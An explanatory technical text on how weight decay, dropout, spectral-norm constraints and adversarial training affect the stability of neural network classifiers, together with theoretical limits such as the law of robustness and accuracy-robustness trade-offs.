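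A smaller r prevents this. Only a fraction r of the models are trained on any given example, so removing it cannot change an averaged prediction by more than r. Subsamples of 1% of the data therefore give a uniform limit of 0.01, even for networks that memorise their training data. However, each network then learns from only 1% of the examples, which will usually make its predictions much less accurate.

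## What the remedies do for stability to small changes in the input

Stability to the input concerns a single trained network with fixed weights, whereas the theorems about training data compare two networks trained on slightly different examples. It depends on how much the layers together can amplify a small difference between two inputs. Large weights allow more amplification, which is the classical reason for expecting weight decay to help. In experiments, weight decay helps somewhat, most clearly when combined with adversarial training. Dropout alone does little against adversarial perturbations.

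### How much the layers can enlarge a change

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖₂, is its largest singular value. It is also the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If two inputs to a layer are a distance d apart, the sums that the layer computes from them are at most ‖W‖₂ · d apart. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart. A network with three layers of weights,

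f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)),

therefore satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

So the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms. If the norms are 3, 2 and 1.5, the constant is at most 9, and an input change of length 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.09. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the same bound for feedforward networks of any depth.

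The bound is exact only if some change in the input reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose that a network has three layers of two units each. The first and third layers double the first number and halve the second, and the second layer does the opposite. Each spectral norm is 2, so the bound is 8, but the three layers together only double the first number and halve the second, so the true constant is 2. With thirty alternating layers, the bound is about a billion and the true constant is 1.

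Real networks show a similar gap. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer so that it has a bound of this kind, and limited the spectral norms throughout training. Their model with 145 million parameters matched an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token after training on four times as much text, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴. The largest number inside the network was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it was operating far from the worst case. A model with a bound of 10, which is small enough to be a real guarantee, had an accuracy of 21.2%. A huge bound guarantees almost nothing, and the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is computationally hard to find.

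The L2 penalty limits the spectral norm only indirectly, because it sums the squares of all the singular values. A matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 has the same penalty as a matrix with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero, but their spectral norms are 1 and 10.

The optimiser Muon makes the connection tighter. Its update has a spectral norm of at most η, the learning rate, while decay shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The two balance when the norm s satisfies

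s = (1 − ηλ)s + η, which gives s = 1/λ.

With Muon and a weight decay of λ = 0.1, a weight matrix whose spectral norm starts below 10 stays below 10, which AdamW does not guarantee. In 2,400 training runs on small images and Shakespeare's text, Newhouse and colleagues found that weight decay gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds with Muon than with AdamW.

### Smaller weights, same decisions

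Lowering the bound doesn't necessarily make a classifier's decisions more stable. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying all the weights of the three-layer network by c therefore multiplies every score by c³.

Like any rescaling of the scores, this changes neither the labels nor the smallest perturbations that flip them. Halving all the weights cuts the L2 penalty to a quarter and the product bound to an eighth, but it also cuts the margin to an eighth, so the bound relative to the margin stays the same. (In a network with biases, the argument works if we also multiply the biases in layer k by cᵏ.)

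Shifting scale from one layer to another also changes the L2 penalty without changing the function. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that penalising each layer's squared spectral norm has the same defect. For example, three layers with spectral norms of 4, 1 and 1 have the same product as three with norms of about 1.59, but the squares sum to 18 and 7.6 respectively. The paper proposes penalising an estimated upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant instead.

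Weight decay can still move the boundary, because it does more than rescale the finished network. Take a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x. The distance from x to its boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖. Suppose the second input is always small, with x = (1, 0.1) and w = (1, 3). The distance is then 1.3/3.16, or 0.41. As in ridge regression, a penalty shrinks the weights on weak inputs most. If it reduces the second weight to 0.3, the distance rises to 1.03/1.04, or 0.99. The large weight on the weak input contributed little to the score but let an adversary change the score easily by perturbing that input.

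How far this applies to deep networks is an empirical question. In the experiments in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), standard weight decay seemed to have little effect on the distribution of margins.

### Penalties on the sensitivity itself

Several methods act on the spectral norm directly. Their effects are easiest to compare on a matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5:

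| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| One step of weight decay that shrinks all weights by 10% | 2.7, 0.9, 0.45 |
| One step of spectral decay of the same strength | 2.7, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation, which divides the matrix by its spectral norm | 1, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Spectral cap at 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonality penalty, which pulls all the values towards 1 | 1, 1, 1 in the limit |

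Spectral decay and capping leave the smaller singular values unchanged, so the layer keeps more of what it has learned. Newhouse and colleagues compared such methods in small CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon. Only capping and spectral normalisation came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay while keeping a lower Lipschitz bound.

One experiment tested whether a smaller Lipschitz bound makes a network more stable. It compared a network trained with Muon and a spectral cap, which had a bound of 15.2, with one trained with AdamW and weight decay, which had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. On 2,000 test images, the first network remained more accurate as adversarial perturbations grew. This is good evidence that the constraint can help at equal accuracy, but the networks also differed in optimiser. Part of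 the 500-fold difference in the bounds may also reflect only the scale of the networks' outputs, since the first network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images.

Small bounds are easier to achieve on simple tasks. A transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the standard model may have been poorly tuned. Their constraints also stabilised training of the 145-million-parameter model, which had no normalisation layers and diverged when its weights were unconstrained.

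A Jacobian penalty measures sensitivity at the training inputs and avoids the looseness of the product. The Jacobian ∇ₓf(x) is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its largest spectral norm over a convex region equals the Lipschitz constant there. The penalised loss is

L(w) + (μ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² over the training inputs,

where μ sets the strength and ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the Jacobian is w, so this is exactly the L2 penalty. For the three-layer network it is

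W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Because the penalty multiplies the matrices before measuring their size, it takes account of how the layers line up, and shifting scale from one layer to another doesn't change it.

The penalty has two weaknesses. It controls the slope only at the training inputs, so a function can be flat at training inputs x = 0 and x = 1 yet rise steeply between them. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores, so the penalty helps only if the classification loss keeps the margins large.

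*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) shows how stability can conflict with classification. A prototype classifier maps each input to a point and compares that point with stored representatives of the classes. The method penalises the map when it multiplies distances near the training inputs by more than a chosen factor. Mapping every input to the same point would satisfy the penalty but ruin the classification, and the paper suggests that training therefore settles at a compromise. On all three datasets, lower factors left more of the penalty unsatisfied. Factors above about 0.7 had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the map below that level.

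### Early tests of weight decay and dropout

Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments on adversarial perturbations included three linear classifiers of MNIST digits that differed only in weight decay. The last column gives the average distortion needed to make the classifier misread every training image:

| Decay strength λ | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
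| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 |

Because the architecture is the same throughout, this comparison isolates the effect of decay better than the one between a linear classifier and a deeper network. Going from the weakest to the strongest decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the classifier, but it also nearly tripled the test error.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explained why linear models are so easy to fool. If an adversary can change every pixel by at most ε, the best attack on a score w · x moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

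ε · Σ|wⱼ|.

Suppose a linear model has 784 input pixels and weights of size 0.1. Changing every pixel by ε = 0.25, with signs chosen to match the weights, moves the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.7, which is √784 = 28 times less. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a logistic regression that distinguished threes from sevens with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the images after such an attack. For deep networks, the paper replaced the signs of the weights with the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient per image.

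The formula contains the L1 penalty Σ|wⱼ|, which suggests that L1 decay could do the work of adversarial training. In logistic regression, with labels y of 1 or −1 and a bias b, training on the worst-case inputs minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε · Σ|wⱼ| − y(w · x + b))).

In adversarial training of a linear classifier, the penalty is inside the loss and fades when the classifier is right by a wide margin. If y(w · x + b) is 10 and ε · Σ|wⱼ| is 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.0003. An L1 penalty of the same size would add 2 regardless of how well the classifier did. In deep networks, L1 decay overestimates the damage an attack can do even more. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for a maxout network, a type of deep network, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients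 allowed training but brought no benefit.

Dropout did not protect the networks either. Without adversarial training, the maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, though attacks that used more computation could still break this early form of it. Training on random pixel noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Dropout's noise is also random, and random noise rarely resembles the worst case. In a later overview, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) noted that many of the networks in this early work used dropout, and concluded that it doesn't seem to offer any robustness to adversarial perturbations.

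Researchers agreed less about L2 decay. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compared two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained with λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Fooling the second took larger perturbations, which looked more meaningful to people. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argued that weight decay appeared superior to adversarial training, which tends to make a network more vulnerable to kinds of perturbation not used in training. They also combined the two methods in a small model that resisted several different attacks. Goodfellow agreed that strong enough decay makes a network robust, but said it greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

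### Overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training became the standard defence, and weight decay now usually serves as a supplement to it. The training problem is to minimise

Σᵢ max over allowed δ of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where δ is the perturbation. The usual method finds δ by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that each raise the loss, and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.

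Adversarially trained networks overfit more than ordinary ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Larger networks had lower robust errors, but longer training raised the robust error for networks of every size.

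Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies on an 18-layer network, choosing the best setting for each:

| Method | Robust error at the end | Lowest robust error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
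| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

No method trained to the end did better than early stopping. Combining L2 or mixup with early stopping gained at most half a point. The lowest errors, in the last column, were selected using the test images. Only extra data brought a large improvement. An L2 penalty strong enough to remove the overfitting entirely made the network fit too poorly. The comparison did not include dropout.

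These results don't make weight decay useless, because the standard recipe that Rice and colleagues started from already included some. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that published methods used three different decay strengths, and that the choice mattered more than many of the proposed improvements. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each strength, kept the most robust version from each run, and tested it with the four attacks used by RobustBench:

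| Decay strength λ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Accuracy under attack rose by almost six percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so someone tuning λ on unaltered images would have seen no reason to prefer one value over another. Raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped with other forms of adversarial training, by about three points in one method and by one to one and a half points in two faster ones. However, 0.0005 was too strong for networks with certain other activation functions, which needed 0.00005.

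Weaker decay made the networks learn faster at first but overfit sooner. The earlier overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because a decay of 0.0005 remained best when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. Their plots suggest that suitable decay moves the decision boundary further from the images.

Smaller weights probably didn't cause the gain directly, because the networks used batch normalisation. Weight decay may instead have helped by making the weight vectors rotate faster. At equilibrium, a fivefold increase in the decay strength λ makes the rotation per step about 2.2 times as large. Pang and colleagues compared decay strengths at a fixed learning rate, so their results can't show whether a higher learning rate would have produced the same gain. The networks are also dated, and the best decay strength may be different for today's much more robust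 models.

### Feedback connections that need dropout

Dropout can help make a network robust when combined with a suitable architecture. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (2025; published in *Patterns* in 2026), Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues studied networks that process the same image for ten time steps and give an answer at each. Some networks had a feedback connection from the top layer to the bottom one, like those in the brain's visual system. The others had no feedback but slightly wider layers, so that both kinds had about 1.6 million weights.

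Greco and colleagues trained networks with and without feedback on CIFAR-10, using either no dropout or dropout at a rate of 0.5. They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations so that the results would not depend on a single random initialisation. All four combinations reached about 70% accuracy on unaltered images, and the networks without feedback did slightly better.

The first test added strong random noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Without dropout, feedback made the networks less accurate as the noise increased. Networks with both feedback and dropout did better than all the others. The second test used the fast gradient sign method with pixel changes of up to 0.05. Networks with both again did best as the attack grew stronger. But feedback also helped somewhat without dropout at high attack strengths, so the claim that feedback needs dropout holds more clearly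 for random noise.

Measurements inside the networks suggest a reason. Dropout alone spread the first layer's activity over many independent directions, while dropout combined with feedback confined it to far fewer. On disturbed images, the signals after feedback carried more information about the class if the feedback network had been trained with dropout. Greco and colleagues propose that dropout stops units from relying on each other, while feedback uses information from the top layer to steady the activity as a whole.

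*Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes further experiments in the *Patterns* version. When Gaussian noise on the units' outputs replaced dropout during training, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage. The effect therefore depends on dropout specifically, not on noise in general. Leaving dropout on during testing lowered the accuracy of every model.

Neither test was severe. Greco and colleagues computed the adversarial perturbations on a separate two-layer network, and attacking the tested networks directly would be stronger. They also drew new random noise at every time step, so a network could average some of it away. Averaging ten independent noisy copies of an image reduces the noise by a factor of about three. The study shows that dropout can change which architecture performs best on disturbed images, but not whether the combination of dropout and architecture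 resists a determined adversary.

### Dropout as a warning of unstable outputs

Reported gains from randomness at prediction time can simply result from weak testing. The randomness obscures the gradient that a simple attack follows, and Rice and colleagues note that stronger attacks defeated many defences that relied on obscured gradients.

Randomness at prediction time can also indicate when an output is unreliable, as Gal and Ghahramani proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). The network processes the same input many times, each time with a new dropout mask. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani argued that this approximates a Bayesian average over the weight settings that are plausible given the data.

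In the earlier linear example, the weight pairs (5, −4) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict 1, but with a dropout rate of 0.5 their outputs have standard deviations of 6.4 and 0.7, respectively. The large spread for the first pair is a useful warning about its prediction.

A common objection is that this spread doesn't measure the uncertainty that remains given the data. The dropout variance depends on the weights, the input and the dropout rate, so more data can't reduce it while the weights stay fixed. Retraining on more data doesn't remove it either, because the shrinkage from dropout in a linear model with uncorrelated inputs doesn't fade as the data accumulate. If the true weight and the input are both 1 and the dropout rate is 0.5, the spread settles at 0.5. If the label noise has variance 1 and the training inputs have size 1, the real uncertainty about the weight is 1/√n, where n is the number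 of examples. It falls from 0.32 with ten examples to 0.0003 with ten million.

Tuning the dropout rate largely removes the discrepancy in this model. The best rate calculated earlier for 1,000 examples, about 0.1%, gives a spread of 0.03, which matches 1/√1000. But the two values no longer match if someone uses the same rate for every dataset, and deep networks have no equally simple rule for choosing the rate.

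The spread can also stay small under an adversarial perturbation, because it measures sensitivity to missing units, not to changed pixels. Suppose an attack shifts a linear score through 784 equal contributions, one per pixel. Dropping half of the pixels at random and doubling the rest leaves the average shift unchanged, with a standard deviation of 3.6% of that shift. Almost every mask then gives the same wrong answer, and the small spread makes that answer look reliable.

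## Limits on accurate and stable classifiers

Weight decay, dropout and adversarial training affect the weights a network learns, but normally not its size. For some data, every network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable to small changes in its input, so no training method can make a network of that size both accurate and stable. Other theorems limit stability in terms of the number of parameters or training examples.

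### When no network of a given size is stable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, constructed classification problems and proved that, once there are enough examples, every ReLU network of a given size gives a wrong answer within a tiny distance of some of those examples. However, a network of another size is both accurate and stable on the same examples.

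The precise statement concerns inputs with two or more coordinates and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Choose any distance ε, however small, and any network size, with hidden layers of m₁, m₂, …, mₖ units. There are data distributions for which the following holds whenever the total number n of training and validation examples satisfies

n ≥ C · max(1/δ³, [q(m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)⋯(mₖ + 1)]^(3/2)).

Here C is a constant, and q can be any positive whole number. With probability above 1 − δ:

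- Some network of this size labels every training and validation example correctly.
- For every network of this size, a single change shorter than ε leads to a wrong answer on at least q of the examples. The change affects at most two coordinates.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the examples, and on every input within a distance of (Cn′/δ)⁻⁴ of them, where n′ is the size of the larger of the two sets.

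The data behind the theorem are simple. The examples lie almost on a line, their labels alternate, and a tiny second coordinate h gives the label away:

| Example | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | h | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | h | 1 |

The correct label depends only on the first coordinate, but a network can classify every example correctly by multiplying the second coordinate by 1/h. A change of size h in the second coordinate then flips the network's answer.

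Setting all the second coordinates to zero shows why every other network of the same size also fails. It moves each example by at most h and puts them all on a line. Along this line, a layer of m₁ ReLU units can bend the output at most m₁ times, giving at most m₁ + 1 straight pieces. The next layer can cut each piece into at most m₂ + 1 pieces, and so on. If there are three times as many examples as pieces, some piece must contain three neighbouring examples, with labels such as 0, 1, 0. The output on a straight piece can't rise above ½ and fall back below it, so the network is wrong on at least one of the three.

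This argument does not depend on how the network is trained. Weight decay would discourage the unstable solution, because that solution needs a weight of 1/h, or 1,000 if h is 0.001. But the network would then have to follow the alternating labels along the first coordinate, and it has too few pieces to do so. Adversarial training would also make the second coordinate useless, and Bastounis and colleagues note that any gain in stability would reduce accuracy. Dropout does not change the network's size at prediction time. Averaging several networks could help in principle, because an ensemble is equivalent to one wider network.

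### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires a great deal of data. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units and q = 1, the product is 1,001², which raised to the power 3/2 is about a billion. For ten such layers, the result is about 10⁴⁵. These numbers must then be multiplied by C, which is at least 4 million under the conditions in the proof.

Part of this requirement comes from the random sampling. About 3 million deliberately placed examples are enough to defeat every network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The theorem instead assumes random draws from a distribution in which most positions are rare, so n draws produce only about n^(2/3) different examples.

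The theorem therefore can't explain the instability seen in practice. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on every training image. For a network of that size, the theorem would apply only with about a million times C examples, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Real images are also unlikely to have labels that alternate along a line.

The stable alternative also has a weak guarantee. Its guaranteed distance falls with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples make it 10,000 times smaller. When C is 4 million, the distance is below 10⁻⁵⁰ for every sample large enough to satisfy the theorem. The distance shrinks because the examples get closer together as the first coordinate approaches zero. However, the network ignores the second coordinate, so changing that coordinate cannot change its classification.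 In the proof, the network has a single hidden layer, whose width grows with the square of the number of examples.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stable network's dimensions must vary with the data. This is true for the problems they constructed, and it means that no fixed network size can guarantee stability for all data. In practice, developers often choose larger networks for larger datasets.

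### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues proved that an algorithm may be unable to find a network even when that network exists. The algorithm can read each training input to any finite number of digits, but never exactly. It must find a network whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible, and report that network's outputs on the training set. For any network size, no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee a probability of success above ½ on every training set.

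The training sets have at least 3(m₁ + 1)⋯(mₖ + 1) examples, and the proof uses the same alternating points. A network of the given size can fit all the labels if h is positive, however small, but not if h is exactly zero, and the best outputs differ between the two cases. An algorithm that has read finitely many digits can't always distinguish them.

The result applies to losses that depend only on the network's outputs, so it does not cover training with an L2 penalty. With a fixed penalty and a small enough h, the weight of 1/h would add more to the penalty than it removed from the rest of the loss. The penalty would therefore remove the sharp difference between zero and nearly zero, but also the perfect fit. Ridge regression makes the same trade-off in directions where the data vary little.

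### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit that needs far less peculiar data. It applies when a model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions, N the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the label noise. If the average squared training error is below σ² by an amount ε, then with high probability

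Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/N),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n points needs only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly needs about nd.

The inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn, then can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. If the labels are 1 or −1 at random, it therefore fits all n of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. Networks with N parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(N − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at least of order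 √(nd/N).

As an example, take 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, so that nd is a million. The labels are 1 or −1, and a random 10% of them are wrong. The best prediction for each input is then 0.8 or −0.8, and the noise variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Without the constants and logarithms, the law gives these lower limits on the Lipschitz constant:

| Average squared training error | With 10,000 parameters | With 1 million parameters |
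|---|---|---|
| 0 (fits every wrong label) | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.18 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.36 (the noise level) | no limit | no limit |

The constant in the simplest version of the proof would make these limits at least a hundred times smaller, so the law describes how the quantities scale, not their actual values. The scaling is nearly the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each example, fits all the labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters, or 1.01 million here.

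Weight decay, dropout or early stopping can leave the training error at the noise level, in which case the law sets no limit (last row of the table). Bubeck and Sellke make this point for early stopping and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation.

Small weights don't help a method that still fits the noise. The law depends on the size of the weights only through a logarithm, and smaller weights slightly raise the limit because they allow fewer functions. Setting weights to zero also raises the limit. If only s weights may be nonzero, s replaces N, apart from a logarithmic factor. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the limit either.

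The law concerns a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and still be almost flat on average. A large Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is easy to fool on new images.

They also applied the law to real datasets, in a comparison they call highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they replaced the input dimension d with an "effective dimension". For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 suggest that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

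"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggested that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion of robust networks at the time. However, it also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives only about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks, so we can't yet use the law to determine whether they were too small.

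### Later versions of the law

Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights to prove the law of robustness, and they showed that the law fails without a limit in networks with two hidden layers. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer obey the law whatever the size of their weights. With m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order ε√(n/m), apart from a logarithmic factor, which matches the law's scaling because such a network has about md parameters.

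The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit adds a crease to the network's output, along a flat surface where the slope jumps. Almost everywhere on that surface, no other crease cancels the jump, so in a function with Lipschitz constant L the jump can be at most 2L. A function with a small L therefore has only slight creases, even if the network that computes it has very large weights. In such networks, no adjustment of weight decay can avoid the limit set by the law while the network still fits the noise.

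Other work relaxes the conditions on the data and the loss. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a lower limit of order √(n/N), without the factor d, for arbitrary data in a bounded region. They also derived a limit of order n^(1/d) that no increase in model size can remove. This limit is higher in few dimensions, where examples crowd together. With a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions and about 1.15 in 100 dimensions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to a broad family of losses, including common ones for classification.

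For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant has the drawback that it depends on the scale of the scores. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This also avoids the problem of a single steep place far from the data. Suppose that a classifier's training error is lower, by ε, than the best error any classifier in its class can achieve on new data. In high dimensions, its average distance to the boundary is then at most of order

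(1/ε) · √(N/(nd)).

With as many parameters as examples, the average distance is of order 1/√d, so the classifier is unstable on typical inputs. A large average distance again requires about nd parameters. The theorem covers finite collections of classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for continuous parameters, using a different measure of stability.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and had higher test accuracy, while measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative. The law makes network size necessary but doesn't guarantee that a wider network will be more stable. The experimental results are consistent with it.

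### Robust learning can need more data

Too few training examples can also prevent stability, even when labels are easy to predict and a stable classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for two overlapping Gaussian clouds in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus independent noise in every coordinate, where θ is a fixed list of d numbers.

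Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation 5. A single training example is then enough for accurate classification. With yx as the weights, new examples have an average score of about 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are extremely rare.

However, the noise in these weights is five times as large as the signal. An adversary who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 · Σ|wⱼ|. Averaging yx over more examples makes the weights less noisy and reduces this sum:

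| Training examples | Score lost to the attack | Average score left | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | −10,300 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 9,800 | 200 | about 43% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 2,500 | about 0.4% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | nearly 0% |

An L2 penalty wouldn't help the classifier trained on one example. The penalised weights would still be a multiple of yx, so every decision would stay the same.

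Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates, so that one example is still enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for robust classification. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm, whatever network or regularisation it uses, has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

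In other problems, a classifier with the right structure can be robust without more data. In a second model, where every input coordinate is 1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or −1 doesn't need them, because rounding undoes the perturbation. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding layer alone gave nearly the best robustness at the time against pixel changes of 0.1.

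No such shortcut exists for natural colour images. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified almost all perturbed CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of perturbed test images. Rice and colleagues later studied this overfitting in detail.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into one part from wrong answers on unaltered inputs and another from answers that change under perturbation. Measuring the second part requires no labels. Using unlabelled images in this way improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

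More data may still not be enough if the rule a robust classifier must learn is too complicated. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a family of problems in which a fragile feature always reveals the label. A simple learning algorithm achieves 100% accuracy on each problem, and a perfectly robust classifier exists for each, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. As in the construction by Bastounis and colleagues, the fragile feature is easy to use and the robust rule is hard to learn. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, so a larger network would not remove the obstacle.

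### Does stability have to cost accuracy?

All these examples have a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem for which no classifier is both, even with unlimited data. The label is 1 or −1, and one feature equals it 95% of the time. Each of d further features is Gaussian, with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is a small number.

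With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 2η = 0.08 can make all the weak features point to the wrong class. The strong feature is much too large for such a change to affect its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e:

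| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the last row. Any further gain in accuracy has to come from the weak features, which the adversary controls.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that weight decay fails to make a linear classifier robust in this problem. With an L2 penalty, the classifier reaches an accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%, under mild conditions on η and the strong feature. The penalty favours spreading the weight evenly over many features. A weight of 1 on the strong feature has the same sum of squares as weights of 0.01 on all 10,000 weak features. But the sum of absolute values, which determines how far the adversary can move the score, is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. Dropout also favours spreading the weight,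 because in a linear model it too penalises squared weights, and all the features here have about the same average size. Adversarial training instead puts all the weight on the strong feature.

In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when there were more. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for simple Gaussian and binary data that additional examples can widen the gap in ordinary error between robust and standard models.

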